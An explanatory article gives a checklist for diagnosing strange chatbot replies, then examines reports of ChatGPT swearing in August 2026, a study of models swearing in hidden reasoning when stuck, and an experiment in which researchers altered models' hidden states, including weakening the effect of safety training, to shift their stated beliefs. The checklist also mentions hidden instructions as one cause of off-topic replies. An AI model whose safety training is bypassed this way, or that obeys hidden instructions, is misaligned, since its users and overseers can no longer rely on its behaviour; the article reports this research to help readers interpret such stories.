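1. **Save the conversation.** A share link preserves the order and wording of the messages, but it doesn't reveal the system prompt, and anyone who has the link can read the chat. The time and the name of the model are also worth writing down.
2. **Repeat the question in a new chat.** If the oddity disappears, the earlier turns may have caused it. If it comes back, they are probably not the main cause.
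3. **Switch off memory and custom instructions, then repeat the question in another new chat.** If the remark now disappears, one of them is the likely source. Since May 2026, ChatGPT has also had "memory sources", which show the past chats, files and other context behind a reply, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade* (2026).
4. **Check the provider's status page.** An entry for that day supports a technical fault, but a clear page proves little, since entries can come weeks late.
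5. **Look for similar reports from the same days.** A shared off-topic subject suggests a hidden instruction, nonsense on many subjects a fault in the computation, and a shared turn of phrase a trained habit.

Repeating a prompt once is seldom enough to reproduce a fault, because the software samples each reply at random. If the fault affects one reply in ten, five new chats will all look normal 59% of the time (0.9⁵). You would need 22 chats for a 90% chance of seeing it at least once.

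The same caution applies to memory. Suppose a remark turns up in three of five chats with memory on and none of five with it off. If memory made no difference, all three would fall in the memory-on group by chance about 8% of the time. That is a reason to suspect memory and run a few more chats, but not enough to be sure memory is the cause.

### ChatGPT's swearing in August 2026

The same checks help narrow down the cause of a change that many ChatGPT users noticed in August 2026. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* (20 August), the journalist Graham Barlow wrote that ChatGPT used the f-word about a character's behaviour while he was discussing an anime series with it. He had written "God damn" but nothing stronger. Colleagues had noticed the swearing too, and he quickly found two Reddit threads about it, so his own ChatGPT memory and settings were unlikely to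 be the whole explanation.

Barlow thought he had found the reason in the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Phonandroid's *ChatGPT est de plus en plus grossier* explains that ChatGPT should avoid swearing by default, but that context can override this without an explicit request. For example, someone who asks it to talk like a real pirate implicitly accepts some bad language. On this theory, ChatGPT had responded to Barlow's strong feelings about the characters.

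The timing is a problem for the theory. Phonandroid dates the latest update of the Model Spec to 18 August, but Jordan News' *ChatGPT uses profanity more frequently as users notice sudden shift*, which relays a Business Insider report, places the surge earlier in the month. خبرني's *ChatGPT بات أكثر استخدامًا للألفاظ النابية.. مستخدمون يلاحظون تغيرًا مفاجئًا*, an Arabic account of the same report, describes two weeks of complaints. Phonandroid also doesn't show that the guideline on swearing was new. Editing the Model Spec doesn't change ChatGPT until OpenAI trains or instructs a model to follow it.

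ChatGPT may still have been copying its users. Several people on Reddit said it answered in their style, and one woman joked to Business Insider that she had corrupted it. But another Reddit user, quoted by Вильтовский in *ChatGPT начал ругаться матом*, had never sworn at ChatGPT, and it swore in its replies anyway. It also swore about a quantity of sliced green onions in a recipe, though the topic gave little reason for swearing.

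A change of model fits the dates better. On 6 August, OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the default for free users and updated GPT-5.6 Sol for Plus and Pro subscribers, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). Most likely, the new models swore more readily, and a user's tone made the swearing more or less frequent. OpenAI declined to comment. A fair test would be to send the same harmless questions to the old and new models, with memory off, and count the swear words, but none of these articles reports one.

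A later study of swearing probably concerns a different problem from the one ChatGPT's users saw. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) describes an analysis by the firm Vals, which searched the transcripts of 102 models for a short list of swear words. It found that 88 of the models never used them. The other 14 swore almost entirely in their hidden reasoning, usually when they were stuck. Runs with swearing succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 39% for all runs. Hard problems may well cause both the swearing and the failure. ChatGPT's users saw the words in finished replies, and a recipe is an easy request.

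### The AI that believed in the Loch Ness Monster

According to a November 2026 headline, Google's AI said it believed in God and the Loch Ness Monster. The story probably comes from the experiment Kim and colleagues published in July. РБК-Україна's *Помилка Google* ("Google's error") covers that study under a very similar headline.

The researchers deliberately altered the models and then gave them questionnaires about their beliefs. There was no error, and no user had received a strange reply. РБК-Україна attributes the change to special prompts, but the paper describes direct changes to the models' hidden states. Live Science's headline, *If AI thinks it's conscious, it's more likely to believe in vampires*, does include the condition.

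The change in belief was also smaller than the story suggests. On a scale from 1 to 6, the models' average score for belief in God was 4.58 before any alteration, 4.81 when the researchers weakened the effect of safety training, and 5.01 when they strengthened the pattern linked to consciousness. The score on 13 questions about the supernatural, on a scale from 0 to 3, rose more, from 1.20 to 1.63 and 2.11 respectively. None of the three models was Gemini, so the results do not show what Google's own chatbot would say about the Loch Ness Monster.
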